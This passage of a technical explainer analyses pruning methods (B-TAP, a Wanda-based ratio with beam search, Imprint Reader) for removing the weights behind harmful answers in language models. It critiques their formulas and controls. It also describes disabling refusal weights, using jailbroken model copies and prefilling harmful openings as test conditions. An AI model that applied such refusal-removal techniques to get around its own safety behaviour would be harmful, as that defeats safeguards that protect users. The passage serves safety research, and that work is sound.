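Even for a single weight, the missing term can reverse the result. For the weight of 0.5 above, the term equals 0.125 times the curvature $H$. If $H$ is −2, the term is −0.25, and deleting the weight lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of raising it by 0.20, which makes the harmful answer slightly more probable.

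Errors also arise when weights depend on each other. Suppose a harmful answer needs a signal that passes through two weights in a row, with strength $a \times b$, and the loss falls by 1 for each unit of signal. If both weights are 1, each has a score of −1, and the estimated rise in loss from deleting both is 2. The actual rise is only 1, because deleting either weight already stops the signal.

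Now suppose that either weight can carry the signal alone, so the signal's strength is $a + b$, capped at 1. With both weights at 1, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradient scores are zero. Deleting one weight also has no effect, but deleting both raises the loss by 1. Pruning by gradient score would therefore miss this pair, although the harmful answer depends on it.

Orgad and colleagues delete about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's parameters, which is 40,000–80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Even 40,000 weights form 800 million pairs, and the scores don't account for any interactions between them. B-TAP computes all its scores before making any cut. Beam pruning recomputes its scores after each cut, which takes some interactions into account but requires more computation.

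The loss also gives some tokens in an answer more influence than others because, as in SFT, tokens to which the model already assigns high probability contribute little to the gradient. In a model that usually refuses, the least probable tokens of a harmful answer are likely to be the first few, so the score may favour weights that matter for starting to comply. Those weights can't fully explain the effect of pruning, because it also reduced harm when Orgad and colleagues supplied the opening of the answer themselves.

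They ran two controls that show how informative the ranking is despite these weaknesses. In the first, they deleted random weights instead of the chosen ones. They took the same number from each weight matrix, matched the sizes closely and excluded every weight B-TAP had chosen. Harmfulness and utility both stayed at the level of the unpruned model, so B-TAP's reduction in harm depends on which weights are deleted, rather than just their number or size.

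For the second control, they kept the top-ranked weights and deleted a similar number from just below them in the ranking. Harmfulness still fell, but less than when they deleted the top-ranked weights. The difference was small when they only supplied the opening of a harmful answer and larger when they also disabled refusals, especially in the two Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. The scores rank weights usefully, but there is no sharp line between those that matter for harm and those that don't.

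A weight can score highly without being the only possible target. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals both with their own positive scores on harmful answers and with an older method that scores refusals directly and deletes about 2,600 times as many weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%, but deleting either one had similar effects on behaviour. The choice of examples can also determine whether the score works. When they applied B-TAP in its usual form to examples of refusals, it didn't properly remove refusal.

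### A target described in a sentence

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, try to find the relevant weights without using examples of the target behaviour. They describe the behaviour in a sentence and use a specially trained model to find the weights associated with that description. Their sentence for safety begins "The update taught me to refuse unsafe or dangerous requests".

To make such a sentence usable, they first train copies of the model Qwen3-14B on thousands of small tasks, each teaching one fact or habit. They save the change in the weights from each task, then add these changes, one at a time, to another copy of the model, the Reader, and train it to describe what each change taught. The Reader is still poor at reading weights. Given 100 attempts per change, it produced at least one correct description for 16% of new habits and 2% of new facts.

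But Chen and colleagues also use the Reader to compute a gradient for every weight, with a loss based on the probability it assigns to the safety sentence. To score an output row, meaning all the weights that feed one output of a matrix, they multiply each weight by its gradient, as B-TAP does, and add up the products. From about 2.1 million rows, they first keep the 50,000 whose gradients are strongest for the safety sentence compared with control sentences. They then delete the rows with the most negative scores from the original Qwen3-14B.

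Removing 0.5% of the rows raised the model's refusals from 57.9% to 64.1% of 1,253 harmful prompts, or about 78 more. When the sentence described a model more willing to comply, refusals fell to 55.4%, about 31 fewer than before the edit. Both shifts are in the intended direction, and gradients from the ordinary model, without the Reader's training, didn't separate the two targets this way. The outputs also stayed readable. But Chen and colleagues count refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they have no results for harmless prompts after these edits, so the model may have become more cautious about everything.

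It is also puzzling that refusals rose. Under the first-order rule behind B-TAP, deleting rows with negative scores should make the target sentence less probable and so weaken the behaviour it describes. Part of the reason may be that the gradients come from the Reader while the deleted rows belong to the original model, but the selection rule needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. For now, a one-sentence description is a much weaker guide for pruning than a few hundred examples.

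### Weight size times input

Si and colleagues avoid gradients so that their method can run on modest hardware. They start from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. Wanda scores each weight by its size and the strength of the inputs it receives. At each token, a weight matrix receives a list of numbers, and each position in the list is an input channel. The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input channel $j$ to output $i$. A large weight contributes little if its channel is almost always near zero, so Wanda would delete it before a smaller weight on a channel whose values are usually large.

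They make two changes. They measure the inputs only at the tokens of the answer and leave out the prompt, on the grounds that unsafe behaviour arises only while the model is writing. They then divide each weight's score on unsafe answers, $S_u$, by its score on safe answers, $S_s$, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{S_u}{S_s + \epsilon}$$

A ratio of 2 is meant to show that a weight is twice as active in unsafe answers as in safe ones. Si and colleagues then standardize the ratios within each matrix, which doesn't change their order.

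The ratio depends on how the score measures the strength of the inputs. Si and colleagues print the score as

$$S = |W| \cdot \sum_{t} \lVert x_t \rVert_2$$

where $x_t$ is the full list of inputs at token $t$, and $\lVert x_t \rVert_2$ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sum is a single number for the entire matrix. Dividing the unsafe score by the safe score then cancels the size of the weight and leaves the same ratio for every weight, apart from tiny differences caused by $\epsilon$. Such a ratio can't rank the weights in a matrix.

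Read literally, the printed formula would also defeat the purpose of Wanda. If every weight in a matrix had the same input strength, Wanda would rank weights by size alone, which is the simpler rule it was meant to improve. Si and colleagues therefore probably computed something else, but they print the same formula in the peer-reviewed version of July 2026 and link to no code that would show what they computed.

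A more plausible reading is that the method measures each input channel separately, with one value per channel:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \, n_j, \qquad n_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t x_{t,j}^2}$$

If so, the ratio can at least tell channels apart, but the size of the weight still cancels:

$$\frac{|W_{ij}| \, n_j^{\text{unsafe}}}{|W_{ij}| \, n_j^{\text{safe}} + \epsilon} \approx \frac{n_j^{\text{unsafe}}}{n_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

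For example, suppose a matrix has three input channels and each answer has two tokens. In the unsafe answer, the inputs are (2, 2, 1) at the first token and (4, 4, 2) at the second. In the safe answer, they are (1, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 4). In both answers, the lengths of the two input vectors are 3 and 6, for a total of 9, so the formula as printed gives every weight a ratio of 1. Measured per channel, the strengths are 4.47, 4.47 and 2.24 in the unsafe answer, and 2.24, 4.47 and 4.47 in the safe one.

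| Weight | Channel | Unsafe score | Safe score | Ratio per channel | Ratio as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.089 | 0.045 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.50 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1.34 | 2.68 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.30 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The weights 0.80 and 0.02 get the same ratio because they share a channel, although the first has 40 times the influence. The ratio therefore ranks whole channels. Deleting the top 10% of a matrix with 4,096 input channels would remove about 410 channels and leave the others almost untouched. The constant $\epsilon$ matters only for extremely small weights. A weight of zero gets a ratio of zero, so its score gives no reason to select it again.

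In the MLP matrix that writes back to the residual stream, each input channel is one neuron, and the weights on that channel are the neuron's value vector. If the norm is per channel, beam pruning removes entire neurons there, much like switching them off in an experiment. Yang and colleagues found that suppressing the most toxic neurons explained little of DPO's effect, but they chose neurons by the direction of their value vectors. Si and colleagues would choose them by how much more active they are in unsafe answers, which could yield a different and perhaps more effective selection.

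### What the gradient adds

The two scores have more in common than their formulas suggest. At token $t$, output $i$ of a matrix is

$$y_{t,i} = \sum_j W_{ij} \, x_{t,j}$$

and the B-TAP score for one weight on one example can be written as

$$W_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \left(W_{ij} \, x_{t,j}\right) \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{t,i}}$$

The term in brackets is the weight times its input. Wanda also measures this product, but only its magnitude. The last factor describes how the loss changes with the output that the weight feeds. Wanda has no such factor, so its score reflects the size of a weight's contribution but not whether that contribution makes the harmful answer more or less probable.

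Suppose two weights of 0.5 receive the same input of 2, and each adds 1.0 to a different output. Raising the first output makes the harmful answer more probable (a slope of −0.2 in the loss), while raising the second makes it less probable (a slope of 0.2). The B-TAP scores are −0.20 and 0.20, and the method would delete only the first weight. The ratio is the same for both, so it can't distinguish them. Parameters that detect danger and steer the model towards a refusal may also be especially active when the text is harmful, so pruning by the ratio could delete them. The search in beam pruning offers some protection, but it evaluates each batch of deletions as a whole and can't keep a useful weight that is grouped with harmful ones.

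A ratio also doesn't show absolute size. A channel with a strength of 0.04 in unsafe answers and 0.01 in safe ones has a ratio of 4, so it ranks above a channel with strengths of 50 and 25, whose ratio is 2. Deleting the weaker channel may change almost nothing.

The scores also treat the prompt differently. B-TAP computes its loss only on the answer, but the gradient flows back through the attention components to the prompt positions, so a weight that affects the answer by processing the request can get a high score. Si and colleagues' ratio is computed only at the answer tokens, so it may miss a weight that has most of its effect while the model processes the request.

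Si and colleagues' score takes much less computation because it needs only forward passes, in which the model processes text as usual while a program records the inputs to each matrix. They report a peak of 18 GB of GPU memory for Mistral-7B, compared with 36 GB for their DPO run on the same model. The method also worked on a version of Mistral-7B with its weights compressed to 8 bits, which makes gradients harder to compute.

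B-TAP needs a backward pass to compute gradients. At two bytes per number, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB and a full set of gradients another 16 GB, not counting the intermediate results that the backward pass must store. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, weights and gradients together take up about 128 GB. An implementation can save memory by processing the layers in groups. Unlike preference training, B-TAP doesn't need extra memory for an optimizer's record of earlier steps.

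| | B-TAP score | Ratio based on Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 412 harmful, 412 ordinary | 32 unsafe, 32 safe |
| Source of harmful answers | jailbroken copy of the model | the model itself |
| Gradients | yes | no |
| Memory | at least 32 GB for 8 billion parameters, if all gradients are held at once | 18 GB for Mistral-7B |
| What it ranks | single weights | input channels, if the norm is per channel |
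| Separates helping from hindering harm | yes, by estimate | no |
| Main blind spots | backup weights and interactions | direction and size of the effect |

Someone with a single consumer graphics card may have to use the ratio, and should then test whether each cut reduces harm, because the ratio alone can't show this. If there is enough memory for gradients, the signed score is the better guide to individual weights, and Orgad and colleagues' comparison with random weights directly supports it. Si and colleagues report no comparable test of their ratio.

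Both studies score parameters on single requests and single answers. Si and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual tokens may miss the wider context that makes an answer unsafe. If a user spread a dangerous project over twenty harmless-looking questions, a classifier would not flag any single answer, so neither method would have anything to score.

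## Choosing which parameters to remove and how many

After ranking the weights by score, researchers still have to decide how many to remove and what to do with a weight that matters for both harmful and ordinary answers. Orgad and colleagues use a fixed rule for both decisions and make all their cuts at once. Si and colleagues cut one part of the model at a time and rescore it after each cut.

### Subtracting one list from another

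B-TAP starts by making two lists. The harm list holds the fraction $q$ of parameters with the most negative harm scores, which are the ones that help most with harmful answers. The protected list holds the fraction $p$ with the largest preservation scores. B-TAP then zeroes every parameter that is on the harm list and not on the protected list:

$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{pres}}(p)$$

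Here is the rule applied to a four-parameter model, with $q$ at 50% and $p$ at 25%. The numbers are invented.

| Parameter | Harm score | Preservation score | On harm list | On protected list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | 0.01 | yes | no | cut |
| B | −0.30 | 0.60 | yes | yes | kept |
| C | +0.24 | 0.05 | no | no | kept |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | no | no | kept |

Only A is removed. B contributes more than A to harmful answers, but removing it would change the loss on ordinary answers by an estimated 0.60. C suppresses harmful answers, so removing it would make the model produce more of them. D has too little effect to be worth removing.

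The result depends heavily on the length of the lists. With $q$ at 25%, the harm list would hold only B, and B-TAP would cut nothing. With $q$ at 75%, B-TAP would also cut D, for almost no benefit. The rule also doesn't compare the two scores, so it keeps a weight that barely makes the protected list, however much harm that weight supports, and removes one that barely misses it.

Orgad and colleagues chose these settings for their three main models (the counts are calculated from sizes of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters):

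| Model | $q$ | Harm list | $p$ | Protected list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.004% | 320,000 | 0.07% | 5.6 million |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.001% | 140,000 | 0.01% | 1.4 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.0007% | 220,000 | 0.007% | 2.2 million |

The protected list is at least ten times as long as the harm list in every model. In Llama, it also seems to rule out most of the candidates for deletion. Orgad and colleagues give an overall range of 0.0005–0.001% of parameters deleted. If Llama falls within that range, B-TAP deleted 40,000–80,000 of the 320,000 candidates, and the other 75–88% must have been on the protected list. Two unrelated lists of these lengths would share only about 220 weights. So most of the weights that matter a lot for harmful answers in Llama also matter a lot for ordinary ones, and B-TAP deletes only the ones that don't. In Qwen2.5-14B,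 where the whole harm list is 0.001% of the model, the same range implies that at most half of the candidates were protected.

### Tuning the two fractions

There is no theory for choosing $p$ and $q$, so Orgad and colleagues try many combinations. For each one, they prune the model, then measure its harmfulness score on the 100 harmful requests set aside for validation and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Among the combinations with a harmfulness score below 0.1, they pick the one with the highest accuracy. If no combination gets below 0.1, they pick the one with the lowest harmfulness score among those that keep at least 90% of the original accuracy, so a model that started at 50% may not fall below 45%.

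For example, a model might answer 69% of the trivia questions correctly before pruning. A light cut leaves it at 67% with a harmfulness score of 0.15, a medium cut at 65% with 0.08, and a heavy cut at 60% with 0.03. With a harmfulness threshold of 0.1, the rule picks the medium cut, even though the heavy one is safer. The threshold is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, so someone with a different use for the model might reasonably pick another cut.

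Trivia questions also test only a narrow range of a model's abilities. The largest losses after pruning were in instruction following, which trivia questions hardly test. Adding an instruction-following benchmark to the tuning might have led to gentler settings. Orgad and colleagues accept that better settings may exist, because they wanted to show that harmful and ordinary abilities can be separated, not to reduce harm as far as possible. For the same reason, they warn against reading much into differences between models in how far harm fell.

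### Cutting one matrix at a time

Si and colleagues choose among whole components, meaning single weight matrices such as the attention output matrix of one layer. Their simplest search, which they call greedy, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the ratio of unsafe to safe activity for every weight, and standardize the ratios within each matrix.
2. Give each matrix a score by adding up the top 10% of its standardized ratios.
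3. In the matrix with the highest score, set that top 10% of weights to zero.
4. Run the examples through the pruned model and compute all the scores again.

The rescoring matters because each cut changes the inputs to every later layer, so a matrix that looked suspicious before a cut may not look suspicious afterward. The search stops when at least 3% of the model's parameters are gone. Si and colleagues then choose the final model by its unsafe rate and by its utility on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations that they don't use in the final tests.

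Greedy search never reverses a cut or checks whether it helped. Beam search keeps several pruned models at a time and tests them as it goes. It starts with the five highest-scoring matrices and makes five pruned models, each with a cut in a different matrix. It then rescores each model and tries its five best next cuts, which gives up to 25 models with two cuts each. It measures how well each of these predicts a set of safe answers and a set of unsafe ones, keeps the best five, and repeats the process.

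Beam search can find a better set of cuts than greedy search. In a hypothetical model, cutting matrix A raises the loss on unsafe answers by 1.0, and cutting matrix B raises it by 0.8. After A, the best second cut adds only 0.1, because it disrupts a pathway that cutting A has already broken. After B, cutting matrix C adds 0.9. If A has the highest score, greedy search cuts it first and raises the loss by 1.1 in total. A beam search that keeps both A and B as candidates for the first cut finds B and C, which together raise it by 1.7.

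### What the search gains

On Mistral-7B, Si and colleagues compared both searches with a one-pass method that removes 3% of the parameters uniformly across the model. The counts below again assume 600 test answers.

| Method | Unsafe rate | Unsafe answers in 600 | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 22.8% | 137 | 8.07 |
| One pass | 11.2% | 67 | 2.70 |
| Greedy search | 1.67% | 10 | 6.96 |
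| Beam search | 1.17% | 7 | 7.13 |

One-pass pruning left the model with a utility of 2.70, which means the judge found most of its ordinary answers close to useless, and it still produced about half as many unsafe answers as before. Si and colleagues blame indiscriminate cutting, which is plausible, since a uniform cut damages every matrix, including those that have little to do with harm. But unlike the searches, the one-pass method also never rescores. Cutting all the matrices that greedy search chose in one step would help separate the two effects, but Si and colleagues don't report such a test. B-TAP also makes all its cuts in one step without ruining the model, so this approach can work if the cuts are few and well chosen.

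The case for beam search over greedy search is weak. Their safety results differ by three answers out of 600, and Si and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for beam search (0.33–2.33%) includes the greedy result. Their utility scores differ by 0.17 points out of 10. On Mistral-7B, beam search took about 41 minutes and greedy search about 8. On the largest of the three Mistral models, beam search took over four and a half hours. Greedy search is a sensible first attempt, and beam search is worth the extra time if the greedy result is poor.

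The size of each cut made a larger difference:

| Share of the matrix cut per step | Unsafe rate | Unsafe answers in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.50% | 45 |
| 10% | 1.67% | 10 |
| 15% | 3.83% | 23 |
| 20% | 5.00% | 30 |

Repeated results for the standard setting vary by six answers, and the gaps between 10% and the other settings are wider than that, so 10% is probably the best of the four for this model. The reasons are less clear. Si and colleagues suggest that 1% is too little to change the model's behaviour. But if every run continues until 3% of the parameters are gone, small steps should remove just as much and only take longer. Their explanation works if the runs with small steps ended early, but they don't report how many parameters each run removed. For 15% and 20%, they suggest that large cuts damage the model's abilities. That would explain lower utility, which they didn't measure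 here, better than it explains a higher unsafe rate. Alternatively, large steps may remove useful weights, including some that support refusals, along with harmful ones.

### A formula with its sign reversed

Beam search needs a number by which to rank its candidates. Si and colleagues printed this one in their preprint of April 2026:

$$L = \text{loss on safe answers} - \text{loss on unsafe answers}$$

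They write that the search keeps the candidates with the highest $L$, and that this favours models that do well on safe answers and badly on unsafe ones. Keeping the highest $L$ would do the opposite, because a low loss means a good prediction. A good candidate might have a loss of 1.0 on safe answers and 4.0 on unsafe ones, which gives $L = 1.0 - 4.0 = -3.0$. A bad candidate with losses of 3.0 and 1.5 gets $L = 3.0 - 1.5 = 1.5$, so the search would keep the bad one.

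The mistake is still in the version that Si and colleagues published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. It is probably an error in the text and not in the experiments, because a search that kept the highest $L$ should have made the models more harmful, but the pruned Mistral-7B assigned lower probability to unsafe answers and higher probability to refusals. An implementation based on the paper should keep the lowest $L$ or swap the two terms.

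Even with the sign corrected, the formula protects useful abilities only loosely. Suppose one cut raises the loss on safe answers by 0.1 and on unsafe answers by 2, while another raises them by 2 and 5. The corrected formula scores the second cut higher, at 3 against 1.9, although that cut does far more damage to safe answers. A limit on the safe loss, like the limit on lost accuracy in B-TAP's tuning, would rule out the second cut.

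### Thousands of weights or millions

With a 3% threshold, Si and colleagues remove roughly 200 million weights from a 7-billion-parameter model. That is 2,500 to 5,000 times the 40,000–80,000 weights that B-TAP removes from a slightly larger model.

The models that Si and colleagues tested may have lost less than 3% of their weights. They report that the pruned Mistral-7B has cuts in 27 matrices, of which 18 are attention output matrices and 9 are second MLP matrices. An attention output matrix has about 17 million weights and a second MLP matrix about 59 million, so one 10% cut in each of the 27 would remove about 83 million weights, or 1.1% of the model. Reaching 3% with the same mix of matrices would take about 70 cuts. Either the search cut many of the matrices more than once, or Si and colleagues chose a final model from before it reached its threshold. They don't say which, so 3% is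 best read as the point where the search stops rather than the amount removed.

Even the lower estimate is at least 1,000 times what B-TAP removes from a model of similar size. This is partly because the steps are so large. A single 10% cut in an attention output matrix deletes about 1.7 million weights, more than 20 times B-TAP's entire cut. If Si and colleagues measure activity per channel, the ratio also can't distinguish between weights that share an input channel, so their method has to remove many weights to reach the few that matter. The starting models differ too. B-TAP's small cuts come from models with safety training, and B-TAP worked much less well on Mistral-7B-Instruct once that model's refusals were disabled.

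The number of weights deleted is a poor guide to the damage done. Orgad and colleagues cite *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, in which Yu and colleagues (2025) found single weights whose removal can cripple a whole model. The protected list is meant to keep such weights from being deleted.

### Where the cuts fall

In all three Mistral models, the search cut only two of the seven kinds of matrix:

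| Model | Matrices cut | Attention output | Second MLP matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 44 | 30 | 14 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 64 | 43 | 21 |

About two thirds of the cuts fall in attention output matrices, regardless of model size. Si and colleagues conclude that attention output and MLP output matrices play a significant role in unsafe behaviour. These are the only matrices that write to the residual stream, so everything a layer contributes to the answer passes through one of them.

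The pattern could also come from how the method scores weights. Under the per-channel reading, the ratio depends on how much a matrix's inputs differ between unsafe and safe answers. The five kinds of matrix that the search never cut all read the residual stream, which carries many kinds of information. The second MLP matrix reads the activations of individual neurons, and the attention output matrix reads what attention has collected from earlier tokens. Both inputs may change more with the topic of the text, which would give these two matrices high scores even if the other five mattered just as much for harm. Forcing the search to cut other matrices and comparing the unsafe rates would help decide between the two explanations.

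The score of a matrix is a sum, so it tends to be higher for larger matrices. A second MLP matrix in Mistral-7B has 3.5 times as many weights as an attention output matrix, so with a similar spread of ratios it would always score higher. Yet most of the cuts are in attention output matrices. Si and colleagues may have averaged the values instead of adding them, which would also be safer for anyone repeating the work.

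Orgad and colleagues tested whether B-TAP's cuts in a few neighbouring layers would be enough. They disabled refusals, supplied the opening of a harmful answer, and applied only the cuts within a chosen range of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, applying all the cuts lowered the harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35. The cuts in the first half of the model lowered it to 0.41, and those in the second half had no effect. The best run of 16 layers matched the full result with 0.32, but the best run of 8 within it reached only 0.61. In the two Qwen models, no run of half the layers came close to the full result. Refusal was far more concentrated, since deleting refusal weights in only five to seven neighbouring layers worked as well as deleting them throughout the model. Limiting the cuts to a few layers would save computation but lose most of the reduction in harmful answers.

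### Checking that the choice mattered

A pruned model may become safer for reasons other than which weights were removed, so Orgad and colleagues ran controls with random and next-ranked weights. They designed the random sets to resemble B-TAP's choice in everything except the score. For example, if B-TAP deleted 500 weights from one matrix, they sorted those weights by size into 20 bands of 25, then drew 25 other weights of similar size from the same matrix for each band. They did this for every matrix and made the whole draw three times. Deleting these random sets changed almost nothing.

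The random control is an easy test to pass, because most single weights in a large model hardly matter and a random draw will mostly pick those. The next-ranked weights are a tougher comparison. Deleting them did reduce harm, but by less than deleting the weights B-TAP chose.

That partial success matters for the choice of $q$ because the benefit of pruning tapers off down the ranking, with no sharp cutoff to show where to stop. A longer harm list would probably keep reducing harm by smaller amounts, while further weakening instruction following in Llama-3.1-8B. Where to stop therefore depends on how much utility the developer will give up.

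Random-deletion controls matter more for beam pruning, but it still lacks them. Deleting 80,000 random weights is harmless, but deleting tens of millions may not be, and damage on that scale could lower the unsafe rate by itself. A matching control would delete a random 10% of the weights in the same 27 matrices, in the same order. If the unsafe rate stayed near 22.8%, that would be good evidence that the ratio finds the right weights. If it fell almost as far as under greedy search, most of the reduction would be due to the choice of matrices.

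## Checking whether the harm can be separated from useful abilities

Separability is the degree to which researchers can remove a behaviour without a matching loss of utility. A low harmfulness score at a single pruning setting is weak evidence of it, because a model that produces only gibberish also scores zero for harm. Orgad and colleagues test for separability by pruning the same model at many strengths and plotting harmfulness against utility.

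### Reading a harm-utility curve

Every pruned version of the model gives one point on the plot. As in B-TAP's tuning, Orgad and colleagues measure utility by TriviaQA accuracy and harmfulness by the StrongREJECT score on the validation requests, after supplying the opening words of a harmful answer so that the model has already started to comply. Joining the points from the lightest cut to the heaviest gives a curve. If harmful answers are separable from ordinary abilities, harmfulness drops steeply at first while accuracy hardly moves. If they are entangled, both fall together. Two invented models show the difference:

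| Cut | Separable: harmfulness | Separable: accuracy | Entangled: harmfulness | Entangled: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Light | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Medium | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Heavy | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

To compare models, Orgad and colleagues set a limit on lost accuracy, such as 0.05 (5 percentage points), and report the largest fall in harmfulness among the settings that stay within it. In the separable model, the medium cut lowers accuracy by 0.03 and harmfulness by 90%. In the entangled model, even the light cut lowers accuracy by 0.09, which exceeds the limit. If harmfulness fell in proportion to accuracy, a drop in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.65 would lower harmfulness by only 7%, which is a useful baseline for the real results.

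The reported figures make the results look somewhat better than they are. Each figure comes from the best of many settings, and the same 100 requests were used both to compare the settings and to produce the figure. Those requests also come from the same collection as the answers used for scoring. Because these conditions favor success, a failure is stronger evidence than a success.

### Before and after safety training

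With a loss budget of 0.05, pruning lowers harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 47.5% in the pretrained version of the same model. Raising the budget to 0.10 increases the pretrained model's reduction to 57.2%, and raising it to 0.20 adds nothing more. If harmfulness fell in proportion to the loss, a loss of 0.05 would lower it by only 8%, so harmful answers are partly separable from useful abilities even in the pretrained model.

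The other models in the comparison gave these falls in harmfulness for the same budget of 0.05:

| Model | Pretrained version | Final instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 18.3% | 65.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 37.1% | 99.1% |

The Qwen models don't fit the pattern, since harm can be separated from useful abilities almost as well in their pretrained versions as in their instruct versions. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data already included examples of refusals, because the pretrained 14B model refused or gave a warning in 48% of its answers before any pruning. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because pretrained OLMo refused or warned in 33% of its answers by the same count, and the next checkpoint in its training did so in 45%, yet the separation is poor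 in both.

These models differ more clearly in how they respond to pruning. Refusals and warnings rose to 79% in pretrained Qwen2.5-14B but fell to 8% and 13% in the two early OLMo checkpoints. Across all models and budgets, the fall in harmfulness correlated with the rise in refusals (correlation of 0.66). Each model contributes several data points, so the evidence is weaker than the number of points suggests.

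### Taking refusals away

A rise in refusals could explain the whole result, because pruning might leave the circuit for harmful answers intact and only make the model more likely to refuse, even after it has begun to comply. Orgad and colleagues check this with a refusal-disabled test, in which they also delete the weights that support refusals and then supply the opening of a harmful answer as before.

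Results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 show why it matters to test with refusals disabled. A pruning budget of 0.10 lowers harmfulness by 90.4% when the model can still refuse, but by only 39.7% when it can't. With refusals enabled, that budget also raises the refusal rate from 40% to 82%. With refusals disabled, a budget of 0.05 lowers harmfulness by 12.2%.

After beam pruning, Si and colleagues' Mistral-7B model shifted towards refusals, so its lower unsafe rate may come largely from refusing more. Beam pruning's larger cuts might also remove some of the underlying ability to produce harmful outputs, but showing that would require a test with refusals disabled.

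OLMo-3-7B is the most informative model here, because researchers can prune checkpoints from successive stages of its training:

| Checkpoint | Can refuse, budget 0.05 | Refusals disabled, budget 0.05 | Refusals disabled, budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Midtraining | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Extension to longer texts | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |
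| SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

After SFT, OLMo's harmful outputs look highly separable from its useful abilities as long as the model can refuse, but less than half of that effect remains once it can't. After DPO, most of the effect remains even when the model can't refuse. Reinforcement learning adds little, which Orgad and colleagues consider consistent with the lack of further refusal training at this stage.

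A budget of 0.10 is generous for these checkpoints because they answer only 43–45% of the trivia questions before pruning, so a 10-point loss is almost a quarter of their accuracy. Under the stricter budget, the DPO checkpoint is still far ahead of the SFT one.

The refusal-disabled test could also miss damage to useful abilities, because Orgad and colleagues measure accuracy before they disable refusals and harmfulness afterwards. The two sets of cuts might do more damage together than either does alone, and the plotted accuracy wouldn't show it. Models with both sets of cuts often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, sometimes just one letter repeated. Giving those models the trivia questions would show whether the incoherence is limited to harmful topics.

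The effect is weaker on unfamiliar requests too. In the refusal-disabled test, pruning reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmfulness on the validation requests by 82.3% within the smaller budget and 97.0% within the larger. Orgad and colleagues also tested their final choice of settings on 150 requests from another collection, HEx-PHI, using openings from a different source, and harmfulness fell by only about half. The settings may not be identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the curves overstate how well pruning works on new requests.

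### Why pruning may depend on preference training

Orgad and colleagues infer from these results a change they call "mechanistic compression". In their account, safety training first adds a tendency to refuse. Further training, possibly DPO, then makes harmful answers depend critically on a smaller set of parameters, which matter less for ordinary answers. The toxicity experiments found that DPO changes individual weights very little, but many small changes could still alter which weights are essential to a harmful answer.

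If this account is right, pruning works best after preference training. With a budget of 0.10, B-TAP reduces harmfulness to 0.28 in pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no preference training, and to 0.03 in the instruct version. These results are evidence against treating pruning, at least with B-TAP, as a full substitute for preference training.

Orgad and colleagues compared existing models and did not run a controlled training experiment, so their results don't establish that preference training causes the change. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo, the loss function, the data and the total amount of training all change, and the series covers only one model. The researchers acknowledge that a definite conclusion needs a more controlled study.

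Such a study could train one copy of the SFT checkpoint with ordinary DPO, a second with DPO but no safety-related pairs, and a third with more SFT on the chosen answers alone. If, in the refusal-disabled test, harm became separable from useful abilities only in the first copy, the likely cause would be learning from pairs of safe and harmful answers. If harm became just as separable in the second copy, the change would not require safety data.

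### Larger models

Among four Qwen2.5 instruct models, harm was easier to separate from useful abilities in the larger ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, Orgad and colleagues couldn't reduce harm without a matching loss of utility. At 7 billion they could, though the loss was still significant. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave the best trade-offs.

All four models could still refuse during this test, so part of the trend may come from larger models having learned to refuse more reliably. With refusals disabled and a budget of 0.05, harmfulness fell by 95.2% in the 14-billion-parameter model and 90.8% in the 32-billion-parameter one. On the HEx-PHI requests, the chosen settings left harmfulness at 0.13 and 0.46, respectively. Orgad and colleagues warn against such comparisons, so these results aren't good evidence that separability declines beyond 14 billion parameters. But they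 leave little reason to assume it keeps improving in much larger models, such as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

### Facts are harder to remove

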